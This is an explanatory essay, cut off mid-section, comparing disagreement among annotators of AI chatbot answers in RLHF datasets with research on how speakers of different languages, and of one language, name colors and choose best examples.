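# Is disagreement between annotators of AI outputs like disagreement about color boundaries?

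## The question, and how human judgments become a reward model

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called annotators, to label, rate or compare a chatbot's answers. They use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new answers roughly as the annotators would. They then use the scores to train the chatbot further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators often disagree, and how a developer should combine their judgments depends on why they disagree.

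In MultiPref, a public dataset in which four annotators compare each pair of AI answers, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed a list of factors in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. The annotators disagreed about which answer was better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this disagreement to length, since people differ in how much detail they want. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements that they sorted by cause, and outright errors in an answer contributed to 14%.

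Two English speakers may pick out the same typical blue but disagree about a blue-green tile, because one of them stops saying "blue" a little sooner. On the shifted-boundary account, annotators disagree in the same way. They put answers in the same order, say from harmless to harmful, and agree about the clear cases at both ends. They differ only in their cut-offs, the point on that scale where each starts saying yes. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give a roughly similar example, in which annotators must tell evaluative religious speech from factual speech. Kraus and Kroll expect high agreement that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a sentence about which religions are the most peaceful is evaluative, but they expect trouble with a sentence about the misery in some men's eyes that ends "Bless them!"

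According to the different-category account, annotators use different criteria rather than one shared scale. They attend to different qualities of an answer, or weigh the same qualities differently, so they rank answers differently. They may not even share a best example. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who writes about struggling with a loss. One group prefers a reply that draws on the user's faith and another prefers a secular one, though neither group is stricter than the other.

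Random error can also cause disagreement, even between people who judge in the same way. Annotators misread, get tired and click the wrong button, and on a close call the same person may choose differently next week. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but these rates are low enough that both accounts need to allow for chance.

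The necklace split looks more like a difference in criteria than in cut-offs. Two people who share a scale of quality should pick the same winner from a pair, even if one is stricter than the other. Their strictness would matter if they were asked whether an answer is good enough. Still, four votes on one pair are too few to rule out a mistake by an annotator.

### Labels, ratings and comparisons

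The simplest format is a yes/no label. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had people read conversations with a chatbot and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about topics such as harm, bias and misinformation. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces one item, which asks whether the chatbot's last response seems unsafe for any reason. In this mild conversation, the user has said that all is well, and the chatbot's last line is "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." In the part of DICES that Aroyo and colleagues analyze, an annotator's judgment of a conversation counted as unsafe if they answered "yes" to any of the safety questions. By this rule, just over 60% of the judgments were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

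A yes/no label doesn't show how close the call was. A rating keeps some of that information. *PluriHarms* (2026) argues that a binary notion of harm cannot handle borderline cases, and it contains 150 prompts with harm ratings from 100 people on a 100-point scale. Scales from 1 to 5 are common for rating the quality of an answer. But one person's 3 may be another person's 4 even when both think equally well of the answer.

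A pairwise comparison avoids this because annotators only choose the better of two answers. In most current versions, they also say how much better it is. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gave annotators six options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie, and asked for a short written reason. MultiPref allows ties. Rating the size of the difference brings back cut-offs, because two annotators may agree on which answer is better but disagree on whether it is "much" better.

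Usually only a few people judge each item. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes one annotator per pair as the convention. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on one label drawn at random from MultiPref's four, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Developers who pay for repeated judgments tend to collect only a few. Wang and colleagues collected three to five per pair, and Aroyo and colleagues report that the same range is usual for safety labels. Larger panels exist mainly in datasets that researchers built to study disagreement. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered 25 judgments per item, using both ratings and comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had at least ten people choose among four candidate answers on each of 2,582 prompts. In one part of DICES, 104 annotators rated every conversation.

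Even when several people judge the same item, the published dataset does not always include their individual judgments. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) wanted to compare groups of annotators on four datasets but could use only two. The other two were PRISM, which has 1,500 annotators but no item rated by more than one of them, and HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset published with combined scores and no record of who gave which rating.

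AI systems now share the labeling work. UltraFeedback (2023) used GPT-4 in place of human annotators, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human and AI labels. But human judgment remained the reference, and Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists for labeling in 2025. The Skywork team kept finding pairs of responses that even trained annotators could not confidently choose between.

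### From comparisons to scores

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Write *r*(*x*) for the score of answer *x*. To learn scores from comparisons, developers need a rule that connects the two, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that *x* beats *y* is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

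P(*x* beats *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))

Suppose the long necklace answer has a score of 2 and the short one a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model gives the long answer a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, of being preferred. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

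Training works in the opposite direction, finding scores from known choices. For each comparison, the developer computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for the long answer and 1.31 for a vote for the short one. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons. If three out of four annotators had chosen the long answer, the total penalty on their votes would be lowest when the model gave that answer a probability of 0.75, which requires scoring it about 1.10 higher than the short one. A real reward model will not match that difference on every pair, because it has to fit many thousands of pairs at once.

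The formula has no term for the annotator, so each answer gets one score that applies to everyone. Score differences add up. If *x* scores 1 higher than *y*, and *y* scores 1 higher than a third answer *z*, then *x* must score 2 higher than *z* and be preferred to it with probability 0.88. The model therefore ranks all possible answers to a prompt along one line, and it cannot represent a second group of people who rank them differently.

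The Bradley–Terry model represents disagreement only as chance. The earlier figure of 0.75 fits two populations equally well: one of identical people who each pick the long answer three times out of four, and one in which three quarters of people always pick the long answer and the rest never do. The model treats these populations as the same, and one label per pair is not enough data to distinguish them.

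How much harm this does depends on the task. Padmakumar and colleagues observe that the method works when everyone would agree that one answer is better, because a single annotator's choice then probably matches that of any future user. Ghafouri and colleagues list three assumptions behind standard practice: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree. They accept these assumptions as a reasonable approximation when the difference in quality is clear and annotators understand the question in the same way, but doubt them for value-laden or loosely defined judgments.

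### What an agreement coefficient measures

Researchers usually report disagreement as a single number. The percentage of matching answers is a poor measure because people can match by chance. If 90% of all labels are "safe", two annotators who label at random in that proportion will agree 82% of the time. Agreement coefficients correct for chance matches. Kraus and Kroll recommend Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa for two or more who all see every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when different people see different items, as is usual in large datasets.

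Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between answers to the same item and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected between two answers drawn at random from the answers to all items. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree fully and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

An invented example shows the limits of the number. Ana and Ben each label the same ten answers as harmful or not, and they differ on four of them, so *D*ₒ is 0.40. Between them they have said "harmful" ten times out of twenty, which makes *D*ₑ 0.53. Alpha is 0.24. At least three different stories lead to it:

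| What lies behind the labels | Both say harmful | Only Ana | Only Ben | Neither | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scale, Ben has the higher cut-off | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Different criteria | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Same scale and cut-off, each slips twice | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.24 |

When Ben merely has a higher cut-off, Ana also flags every answer he flags. When the two use different criteria, each flags answers that the other lets pass, and a difference in cut-offs on a single scale cannot produce that pattern unless someone makes an error. But a couple of slips each can produce exactly the same table. To tell different criteria from slips, someone would have to ask Ana and Ben again and see whether their answers stay the same. Cohen's kappa, which takes account of how often each person says yes, is 0.31 for the difference in cut-offs and 0.20 for the other two cases, but a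 reader who sees only one of these values in a paper cannot tell what caused the disagreement.

A similar problem arises with ratings. If Ben always rates answers one point lower than Ana, they rank the answers in the same order, but alpha still falls because their scores differ.

Published agreement scores for comparisons of AI answers can be low. Zhang, Wang and colleagues computed a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large gaps more than small ones, and found 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the winner in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Expertise does not seem to prevent disagreement. Two of MultiPref's four annotators on each pair are screened experts, and Jha found that they disagree with each other on 50.1% of items. In DICES, a dataset of safety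 labels, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of 123 annotators for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, and still found a great deal of disagreement. They write that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from error and bad task design.

Annotators can reach a high agreement coefficient and still produce poor labels. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence whose designers pursued agreement so single-mindedly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Hardly any viewer would have agreed with that classification.

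Filtering can also raise measured agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, compared with 0.389 for HelpSteer2. They credit careful recruitment, quality control and filtering. For each pair of responses, they kept the three judgments closest to one another, and they discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. The HelpSteer2 figure covers all annotations and comes from ratings converted into preferences, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But this kind of filter is bound to raise agreement, and it removes an outlying judgment whether the annotator made a mistake, had a different cut-off or had a different idea of a good answer.

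## What color surveys found about best examples and boundaries

The idea that speakers share a typical blue but disagree about where blue ends comes from research on color words in different languages. In their 1969 book *Basic Color Terms*, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages. They first questioned a speaker of each language to find the smallest set of simple words that could name any color. English has eleven of these basic color terms: black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, orange, pink, purple and gray. They then showed the speaker a board of 329 colored chips. For each word, the speaker marked every chip it could name and pointed out the best example. The best examples seemed to fall in the same few places on the board, whatever the language. Berlin and Kay concluded that the basic terms of every language come from a stock of eleven universal categories, which enter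 a language in a partly fixed order.

*Resolving the question of color naming universals* (Kay and Regier, 2003) lists the main objections to this work. Seventeen of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies, and most of the 20 had only one speaker in the study. Berlin and Kay did all the testing in the San Francisco Bay Area, and every speaker also spoke English, so the similarities might have come from contact with English or from industrial life in general. They also judged the clustering by eye, and people sometimes see clusters in random points.

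### How the World Color Survey worked

Kay, Berlin and their collaborators began the World Color Survey in 1976 to answer these objections. Kay and Cook (2015) report in *World Color Survey* that linguist-missionaries in SIL International's network gathered the data where each language was spoken. They covered 110 unwritten languages from 45 families, averaging 24 speakers per language, and looked for people who spoke no other language.

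The survey used 330 chips from the Munsell system, which arranges colors by hue, lightness and saturation. Of these, 320 covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each at the highest saturation available. The other ten were black, white and shades of gray.

In the naming task, the fieldworker showed the chips one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, and asked for a short name for each. The answers show which chips a speaker gives each name, and so where the boundaries lie. Berlin and Kay's speakers saw the whole board at once and could draw a neat line around a region, whereas in the survey any neat region had to emerge from 330 separate answers.

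In the second task, on best examples, the fieldworker showed the speaker the full board and asked them to point to the chip or chips that best represented each basic term. These choices identify the clear cases, also called focal colors, but not the full range of colors each term covers.

To compare answers across languages, researchers need to know how far apart two colors are, and the Munsell system has no suitable measure of distance. They therefore convert each chip to a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional color space designed so that distances have a psychological meaning. One coordinate, L\*, is lightness. The other two, a\* and b\*, form a plane in which the angle gives the hue and the distance from the center gives the saturation. The distance between two colors is

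*d* = √((ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)²)

where Δ means the difference between the two colors on that coordinate. Chips that differ by 3, 4 and 12 on the three coordinates are 13 units apart.

The centroid of a color word is the average position of all the chips a speaker calls by that word. Kay and Regier averaged the centroids of a language's speakers and then took the chip closest to the result. A centroid depends on the word's boundary, so it can move even when the speaker's best example stays the same. Suppose two people pick the same chip as the best blue, and then one of them starts calling turquoise chips "blue" as well. That person's centroid for blue moves toward green.

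### The case for shared best examples

Kay and Regier first tested whether centroids from different languages lie closer together than chance would predict. For each word's centroid in each language, they found the nearest centroid in every other language and added up all the distances, so a low total means tight clustering.

To estimate the total expected by chance, Kay and Regier rotated each language's centroids around the hue circle as a rigid set, choosing a random angle for each language. One language's red might then sit where another had its green, but the words within each language kept their spacing. This made a better comparison than points scattered entirely at random, because any usable color vocabulary spreads its words across the range of colors. They repeated the rotation 1,000 times, and the real total was lower than every random total.

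Kay and Regier used the same method to show that the survey's languages resemble Berlin and Kay's 20 more than would be expected by chance. This held even after they removed the three unwritten languages of nonindustrialized societies from the 20. Contact with industrial societies therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

This test used only the naming data, so it measures where categories lie, not which chips people consider best. Its result is also compatible with large differences between languages. Most of the survey's languages have one word for both green and blue, which may be why one cluster of centroids lies between English green and English blue.

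In *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories*, Regier, Kay and Cook (2005) counted how often speakers of any language chose each chip as a best example. The choices peaked at the lightest chip (2,048), the darkest chip (1,988), yellow (752), red (668), green (351) and blue (253). All six peaks lie at or near the best examples of the English words, though for the four hues the English comparison rests on one American speaker. Blue, the usual illustration of a shared best example, has the lowest peak, perhaps partly because so many of the languages have no separate word for it.

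Regier and colleagues then compared best examples with centroids. For each survey language, they added up the distances from each of its words to the nearest word in each of Berlin and Kay's 20 languages. The total averaged 5,597 for best examples and 6,392 for centroids. Best examples were therefore about 12% closer, and the difference was much too consistent across the 110 languages to be due to chance. If a best example were just the center of its category, the two totals should have been about equal. But the centroids also cluster, so the contrast between stable best examples and variable categories is a matter of degree.

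Their third study tried to predict boundaries from best examples. The model places a bell-shaped Gaussian curve around each best example in CIELAB space. Each chip then takes the word whose curve is highest at that point:

word for chip *i* = the word *f* with the largest *p*<sub>*f*</sub>(*i*)

Here *p*<sub>*f*</sub>(*i*) is the height of word *f*'s curve at chip *i*. The curves can differ in width. In an invented case, two best examples are 40 units apart. If their curves have the same width, the boundary falls halfway, 20 units from each. If one curve has a width of 5 and the other a width of 10, the boundary falls about 16 units from the narrow one's best example and 24 from the wide one's. Two languages can therefore have the same two best examples but different boundaries between them. Boundaries also move when a language has fewer words, because the remaining words then cover the chips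 that another word would have named.

Regier and colleagues applied the model to Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic color terms. The model assigned the correct name to 90% of the chips when it used the best examples that Berinmo speakers had chosen. It assigned the correct name to 84% when it used the survey's overall peaks instead, each of which was only one chip away in hue from the Berinmo choice. Small differences between languages in their best examples may therefore explain some of the differences in their boundaries.

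The researchers acknowledge that a good fit to Berinmo is not surprising, because they had adjusted five widths to match the same data. They then tried a harder test on four West African languages, Bete, Ejagam, Wobé and Yacouba, whose color words center only on black, white and red. They kept their three Berinmo widths for these colors and removed yellow and green from the model. The model named between 84% and 90% of the chips correctly, although the boundaries in these languages look quite different from those in Berinmo.

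These percentages probably make the predictions look more precise than they are. With only three or five color words, many chips lie well inside a category, where even a rough model will get them right. The chips near the boundaries are the informative ones, but an overall percentage combines them with the rest.

### The case that boundaries come first

Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, had already studied Berinmo and come to the opposite conclusion. They argued that people learn the boundaries between color words from their language. Best examples come later, as people get a sense of the middle of each category.

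Their main example is the boundary between two Berinmo words, *wor*, which covers yellow, orange, khaki and brown, and *nol*, which covers green, blue and purple. Briscoe recounts in *Colour Categorization and Categorical Perception* that Berinmo speakers eat tulip leaves, which are bright green when fresh and soon turn yellow. The leaves stop being good to eat when their color changes from *nol* to *wor*. Speakers have a practical reason to agree on that boundary and much less reason to agree on the best example of *nol*.

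Roberson and colleagues accept one strong constraint on color words, that similar colors go together. No language should have a word that covers both yellow and blue but excludes the green between them. This constraint doesn't determine where a category must lie, however.

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider found that speakers of Dani, a New Guinea language with two basic color terms, remembered the best examples of English color words more accurately than other colors, which suggested that those colors stand out even to people with no words for them. Roberson and colleagues repeated the test with Berinmo speakers and found no such advantage. They also found that the best examples of some Berinmo words were widely scattered. In memory tests, Berinmo speakers distinguished colors more accurately when the colors fell on opposite sides of the boundary between *wor* and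 *nol*, but not when they fell on opposite sides of the English boundary between blue and green.

Because one small, remote community might have been unusual, Roberson, Davidoff and colleagues ran similar tests with speakers of Himba, the language of semi-nomadic herders in northern Namibia (*Color categories*, 2005). Himba also has five basic color terms. When asked for the best example of *zoozu*, which a dictionary translates as "black", only 35% of speakers chose a black chip. Others picked a light blue or a medium green. This is striking because black has one of the two strongest peaks in the World Color Survey.

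In the memory test, 24 Himba speakers saw a chip for five seconds, waited 30 seconds and then tried to find it on a board of 160. They remembered the best examples of English color words no better than colors that English speakers find hard to name. They did better with chips that were focal only in Himba than with chips that were focal only in English, and a new analysis of the Berinmo data gave the same result. For this comparison, however, the researchers counted a chip as focal if nearly all speakers gave it the same name, not if speakers chose it as the best example.

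In another test, twelve Himba speakers looked at three chips at a time and said which two were most alike, "in the way that brothers look like each other". Near the boundary between the Himba words *dumbu* and *burou*, 76% of their choices matched the ones predicted from the words, compared with 47% for English speakers on the same chips, which is close to chance. At the boundary between blue and green, English speakers made the predicted choice more often than Himba speakers did.

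#### Replies and counter-replies

Regier and colleagues reply that Berinmo fits the general pattern better than it first appears. The board that Roberson and colleagues used had half as many hues as the survey's and no neutral chips, so it included none of the six chips at the survey's peaks. Berinmo speakers' choices still clustered close to those peaks. Yaminahua, a language of Peru, also has boundaries much like Berinmo's, which would be a surprising coincidence if each community could put its boundaries almost anywhere.

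Another possible explanation for the effects of boundaries on memory is that a person who has to remember a color for a few seconds remembers its name, which helps only if the two colors to choose between have different names. Wakui (2025) raises this problem with the Himba memory results in *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual*. Names also affected the task of judging three visible chips, which doesn't require memory, in an experiment by Paul Kay and Willett Kempton that Briscoe describes. English speakers exaggerated the difference between chips on either side of the boundary between blue and green. The exaggeration disappeared when the experimenters arranged the task so that names were no help.

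Kay and Regier (2007), in *Color naming universals*, argue that the relativists have confused two questions. The first is whether color naming depends mainly on local convention. The second is whether people who name colors differently also remember and judge them differently. The answer to the second could be yes even if the answer to the first is no, because people might use their own words to remember colors even if something universal limits which colors those words can group together.

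The Berinmo and Himba memory tests therefore don't show that boundaries come first, but they do weaken the case for universal best examples. The memory advantage Heider reported had been the main sign that some colors are special regardless of language. Without it, the case depends largely on the clustering itself. Briscoe reports a common objection that calling the clustered colors "salient" names the pattern without explaining it.

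Roberson and colleagues also suggest why color words might be similar across languages without universal best examples. Words spread through contact, as *burou* did when Himba speakers borrowed it from their Herero neighbors. Once a language has words for light, dark and red, it makes sense for the next words to cover areas far from those three and from each other.

They also suspect that vivid chips exaggerate the similarities. Himba and Berinmo speakers' naming matched fairly well on highly saturated chips, with an agreement score of 0.61, but the score fell to 0.27 on dull chips. Apart from ten neutral chips, the World Color Survey used only the most saturated chips available.

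The survey also assumes that every language has words for the whole range of colors. *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms* disputes this with a case study of one language and suggests that several others have only the beginnings of a color vocabulary. Kay and Cook report that the languages critics had cited as exceptions fit the universal tendencies, but that a few other languages did not.

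### Best examples as representative colors

Abbott, Griffiths and Regier (2016) combine parts of both views in *Focal colors across languages are representative members of color categories*. Regier had helped write the 2005 case for universal best examples, but here the three agree with Roberson and colleagues that best examples follow from categories. They deny, however, that the categories themselves vary freely.

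In their explanation, a color word is useful if it lets a listener work out roughly which color the speaker means, so the colors that share a word should be similar. Color space is also irregular. For instance, it bulges around red and yellow, where colors can be more saturated. Some ways of dividing the space are therefore more informative than others, and unrelated languages often develop similar categories, which lead to similar best examples.

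The first part of this explanation has some independent support. *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (2025) had language models learn random color vocabularies and pass them on over simulated generations. The vocabularies became more efficient and more like those of human languages. But the explanation seems to work better for small vocabularies than for large ones. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* (2017) examined an earlier version of the explanation, which scores a vocabulary by how well it keeps similar colors together and dissimilar ones apart. French, with eleven color terms, scored lower than 841 of 1,000 random divisions of the colors into eleven groups.

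Abbott and colleagues' account of best examples doesn't depend on this explanation being right, because it takes each speaker's categories as given. It uses a measure of representativeness that Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths developed to explain a common intuition about coins. A fair coin has a 1 in 32 chance of producing HHTHT, where H is heads and T is tails, and the same chance of producing HHHHH, though most people think HHTHT is more likely. But HHTHT is a better example of what a fair coin does, because a biased coin could easily have produced HHHHH.

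For colors, the representativeness of chip *x* as an example of term *t* is

*R*(*x*, *t*) = log [ *p*(*x*|*t*) / Σ *p*(*x*|*t*′) *p*(*t*′) ]

where the sum runs over all the speaker's other terms *t*′. The top of the fraction, *p*(*x*|*t*), is the height at *x* of a Gaussian curve fitted to the chips the speaker called *t*. The bottom does the same for the other terms, giving more weight to those that cover more chips. A chip therefore scores high if it is typical of its own category and untypical of the others.

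If the only alternative to a fair coin is one that lands heads 90% of the time, that alternative produces HHHHH with probability 0.59 and HHTHT with probability 0.007. A fair coin produces either sequence with probability 1/32. Dividing 1/32 by each of the other probabilities and taking the natural logarithm gives −2.9 for HHHHH and 1.5 for HHTHT, so HHTHT scores higher. Similarly, a chip at the exact center of blue may score lower than one a little farther from green, because green is a less likely alternative for the second chip.

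Abbott and colleagues compared this model with four others. For every category of every speaker in the survey, each model ranked all 330 chips from best example to worst, using only that speaker's naming data. The researchers checked each ranking against the chips the speaker had chosen as best examples. They also measured how far each model's overall pattern of best examples was from the real one, counting a similar chip as a smaller error than a dissimilar one. Lower numbers are better on both measures.

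| Model | What makes a chip a good example | Distance from real pattern | Languages where it did best | Average rank of chosen chip | Languages where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Typical of its category, untypical of others | 1.17 | 76 | 27.67 | 104 |
| Exemplar | Similar to all the chips in its category | 1.64 | 24 | 38.98 | 5 |
| Likelihood | Typical of its category | 1.74 | 6 | 42.65 | 1 |
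| Prototype | Close to the centroid | 1.96 | 3 | 48.30 | 0 |
| Chroma | Close to the most saturated chip | 2.13 | 1 | 78.51 | 1 |

Representativeness did best on both measures and in most languages. On average, it still ranked more than 25 chips above the one the speaker chose. A random ranking would have put that chip about 165th.

The prototype model's low score affects how to interpret the 2005 study, which found that best examples cluster more tightly than centroids and took this as evidence against the view that best examples follow from categories. That argument works only if a best example that follows from a category must be its center. On Abbott and colleagues' account, neighboring categories matter too, so a best example can depend on its category without being at the center. A different kind of experiment also suggests that best examples are not just category centers. *Invariant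 categorical color regions across illuminant change coincide with focal colors* (2023) studied which color names stay the same when the lighting changes. It found that the names of focal colors are particularly stable, and not simply because these colors are at the center of their categories.

#### Categories with unusual extents

Universal best examples and representativeness predict nearly the same choices for ordinary categories, but different choices when a category covers an unusual set of colors. If some colors are best examples for everyone, speakers should keep choosing them as long as they fall inside the category. If best examples depend on the category, speakers' choices should change with the colors it covers.

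Abbott and colleagues therefore added a universalist model. It scores each chip by how many speakers in the whole survey chose it as a best example of any word, and gives chips outside the category a score of zero. They measured how unusual a category was by its average distance from every other major category in the survey. The distance between two categories was the largest distance from any chip in either category to the nearest chip in the other.

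The universalist model was best for many of the ordinary categories. As categories became more unusual, the representativeness model was best for a growing share of them, even though the universalist model had the advantage of scores derived from the same choices it was used to predict.

This is good evidence that best examples and boundaries vary together, and it counts against a fixed set of best examples. It is weaker evidence about which comes first. Regier and colleagues had already found that Berinmo boundaries are easier to predict from Berinmo speakers' best examples than from the survey's overall peaks. One model predicts the boundaries from the best examples, another predicts the best examples from the categories, and both do reasonably well. A survey that records each speaker once cannot show which a child learns first, or which changed first in a language's history.

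### What the analogy takes from the color data

The claim that people share best examples but differ on boundaries is therefore one side's reading of the color data. The shifted-boundary account of annotators relies on a similar claim. If Roberson and colleagues are right, people agree about clear cases because they agree about boundaries, so we have less reason to expect that agreement among people whose boundaries differ. Abbott and colleagues' results suggest that people with similar boundaries will usually have similar best examples, but that a large enough change in a boundary will also change the best example. A small difference between two people's best examples would then be weak evidence that they use different criteria.

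Many differences between languages are also larger than a shifted boundary. Berinmo has no boundary between green and blue, because *nol* covers both, so Berinmo and English speakers do not disagree about where it lies. The difference between Himba and Berinmo is closer to the example of the blue-green tile. Both languages have five basic terms, and the Himba boundary between *dumbu* and *burou* is only slightly away from the Berinmo boundary between *wor* and *nol*. Even so, when Roberson and colleagues showed both groups chips from this region, each group's judgments of similarity followed its own boundary.

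A difference between colors and safety labels may also help the shifted-boundary account. Colors vary in three dimensions, and blue has neighbors on several sides, so a change in any neighboring category can affect which blue seems best. If annotators share a single scale from harmless to harmful, the clearest case of a harmful answer is at the far end, and moving the cut-off will not change it. Doubts about whether colors have fixed best examples would then matter less for these labels. But whether annotators share a scale is the point in dispute, and the color survey cannot settle it. The survey also mainly compares languages, while the annotators of a dataset often share one.

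## How speakers of the same language differ in naming colors

Annotators who share a language and a set of instructions are more like two English speakers looking at the same tile than like an English speaker and a Berinmo speaker. Speakers of the same language can differ greatly in how they name colors, but averages for whole languages hide these differences. *Individual and Population Differences in Focal Colors*, by Webster and Kay, reports that Berlin and Kay had already noticed this in 1969. The best examples of colors chosen by their speakers of different languages were more alike than those chosen by 40 speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language.

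### Asking the same speaker again

A difference between two speakers means little if each would answer differently on another day. Berlin and Kay had speakers mark the best example and boundaries of each color more than once. A speaker's best example rarely moved by more than two color chips between trials, but the boundaries shifted. Speakers pointed to best examples easily but hesitated over boundaries and asked for clearer instructions. Berlin and Kay judged boundaries unreliable and based their analysis mainly on best examples. *Basic Color Terms and Basic Color Categories*, which reviews their work, reports that speakers of the same language also agreed poorly with one another about boundaries.

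Some of the disagreement about a blue-green tile comes from each person's answers varying from one trial to the next, rather than from lasting differences between people. Suppose Ana and Ben each name the colors in the same row of chips several times, going from green to blue. Ana stops saying "green" somewhere between chips 5 and 7, and Ben somewhere between chips 6 and 8. Ben stops a little later on average, but on any single trial either of them might stop first.

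Brown and Lindsey (2023), in *The color communication game*, found a similar inconsistency in the use of color words. They had English and Somali speakers name 30 color samples on a tablet. Later, the players saw color words, including some of their own, and tried to pick the sample each word had described. A player who had called three samples "green" and still used the word for the same three would choose correctly about a third of the time by guessing among them. Players generally did worse than this calculation predicts. Brown and Lindsey suggest that players knew their own words but had forgotten exactly which samples they had used them for.

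### People differ over pure green

A person's best example of a color can be stable and still differ from other people's. Much of the evidence comes from vision researchers, who ask people to find a pure hue, such as a green with no trace of blue or yellow. This tests the common assumption that everyone has the same clear cases, although it isn't quite the same as choosing the best example of "green" from a board of chips, where lightness and saturation also vary.

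Webster and Kay report that the wavelength chosen as pure green differs between people by up to 80 nanometers, more than a quarter of the visible spectrum. People rarely see light of a single wavelength, but the differences remain large with more ordinary colors. In one experiment, 51 people with normal color vision chose pure hues from moderately saturated colors, and their greens covered 60 degrees of the hue circle. Some answered inconsistently, but the range among those who answered reliably was still about 45 degrees, so carelessness cannot explain most of it. People agreed more closely on the other hues, although one person's pure yellow could still look clearly reddish or greenish to someone else.

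Webster and Kay looked for a physical cause but found no convincing one. The lens of the eye absorbs more short-wavelength light as people age, yet older and younger people choose much the same pure hues. The ratio between two of the three types of color receptor varies more than thirtyfold from person to person, far too much to explain the range of choices. A person's choices for different hues are also largely independent, whereas differences in the lens would shift several hues together. Someone with an unusually yellowish pure green, for example, may have an ordinary pure blue. No general trait, comparable to being a strict or lenient judge, seems to explain all of a person's choices.

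Webster and Kay then turned to the World Color Survey and picked out words whose best examples lay near English red, green, blue or yellow. Best examples varied markedly more among the speakers of one language than the average best examples varied between languages. Part of this result is arithmetic. An average over 24 people varies less than the individuals do, by a factor of √24, or about five, even if their language makes no difference at all. (Webster and Kay put the factor at about ten because they used the number of languages, 110, where the calculation needs the number of speakers in each.)

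The average of speakers' best examples of a color varied roughly two to four times as much between real languages as between random groups of 20 speakers drawn from the whole survey. Speakers of one language therefore have something in common, but they are far from sharing a single best example.

The disagreement has limits, at least for some colors. On a board with 40 steps of hue, the standard deviation between languages was 0.67 steps for the average best red and 0.81 for the average best yellow. The two clusters were 7.8 steps apart, roughly ten times those standard deviations. Orange lies about halfway between them, but only one of the 110 languages had a word that most of its speakers centered near orange. Individual speakers must vary more than these averages do, but the gap between red and yellow is still wide compared with the differences Webster and Kay found between communities.

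People who speak the same language can differ in their average color choices. In a study that Webster and Kay describe, students in Reno, Nevada, and several groups in India chose the best examples of colors from a board of chips. Some of the Indian participants were students in Chennai who took the test in English. The most popular hues for red and yellow were the same in every group, but the Indian participants' average red and yellow were both closer to orange than the Reno students'. The difference persisted in both daylight and incandescent light, so the lighting during the test probably did not cause it.

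Green and blue are less clear-cut, because many languages use one word for both. Across the survey, speakers' choices of the best example of such a word cluster around two colors, one near English green and the other near English blue. Two speakers could use the word for the same chips and disagree completely about its best example. Averaging their choices might produce a turquoise that neither would pick. In earlier work that Webster and Kay cite, Lindsey and Brown argued that some speakers treat the whole range as one category, since the two clusters are less distinct than they are in languages with separate words. An averaged turquoise may therefore describe those speakers accurately but not others who speak the same language.

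### Several naming systems in one language

In *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity*, Lindsey and Brown (2009) compared the survey answers of 2,367 individual speakers to find which of them divided up the colors in the same way, whatever their language.

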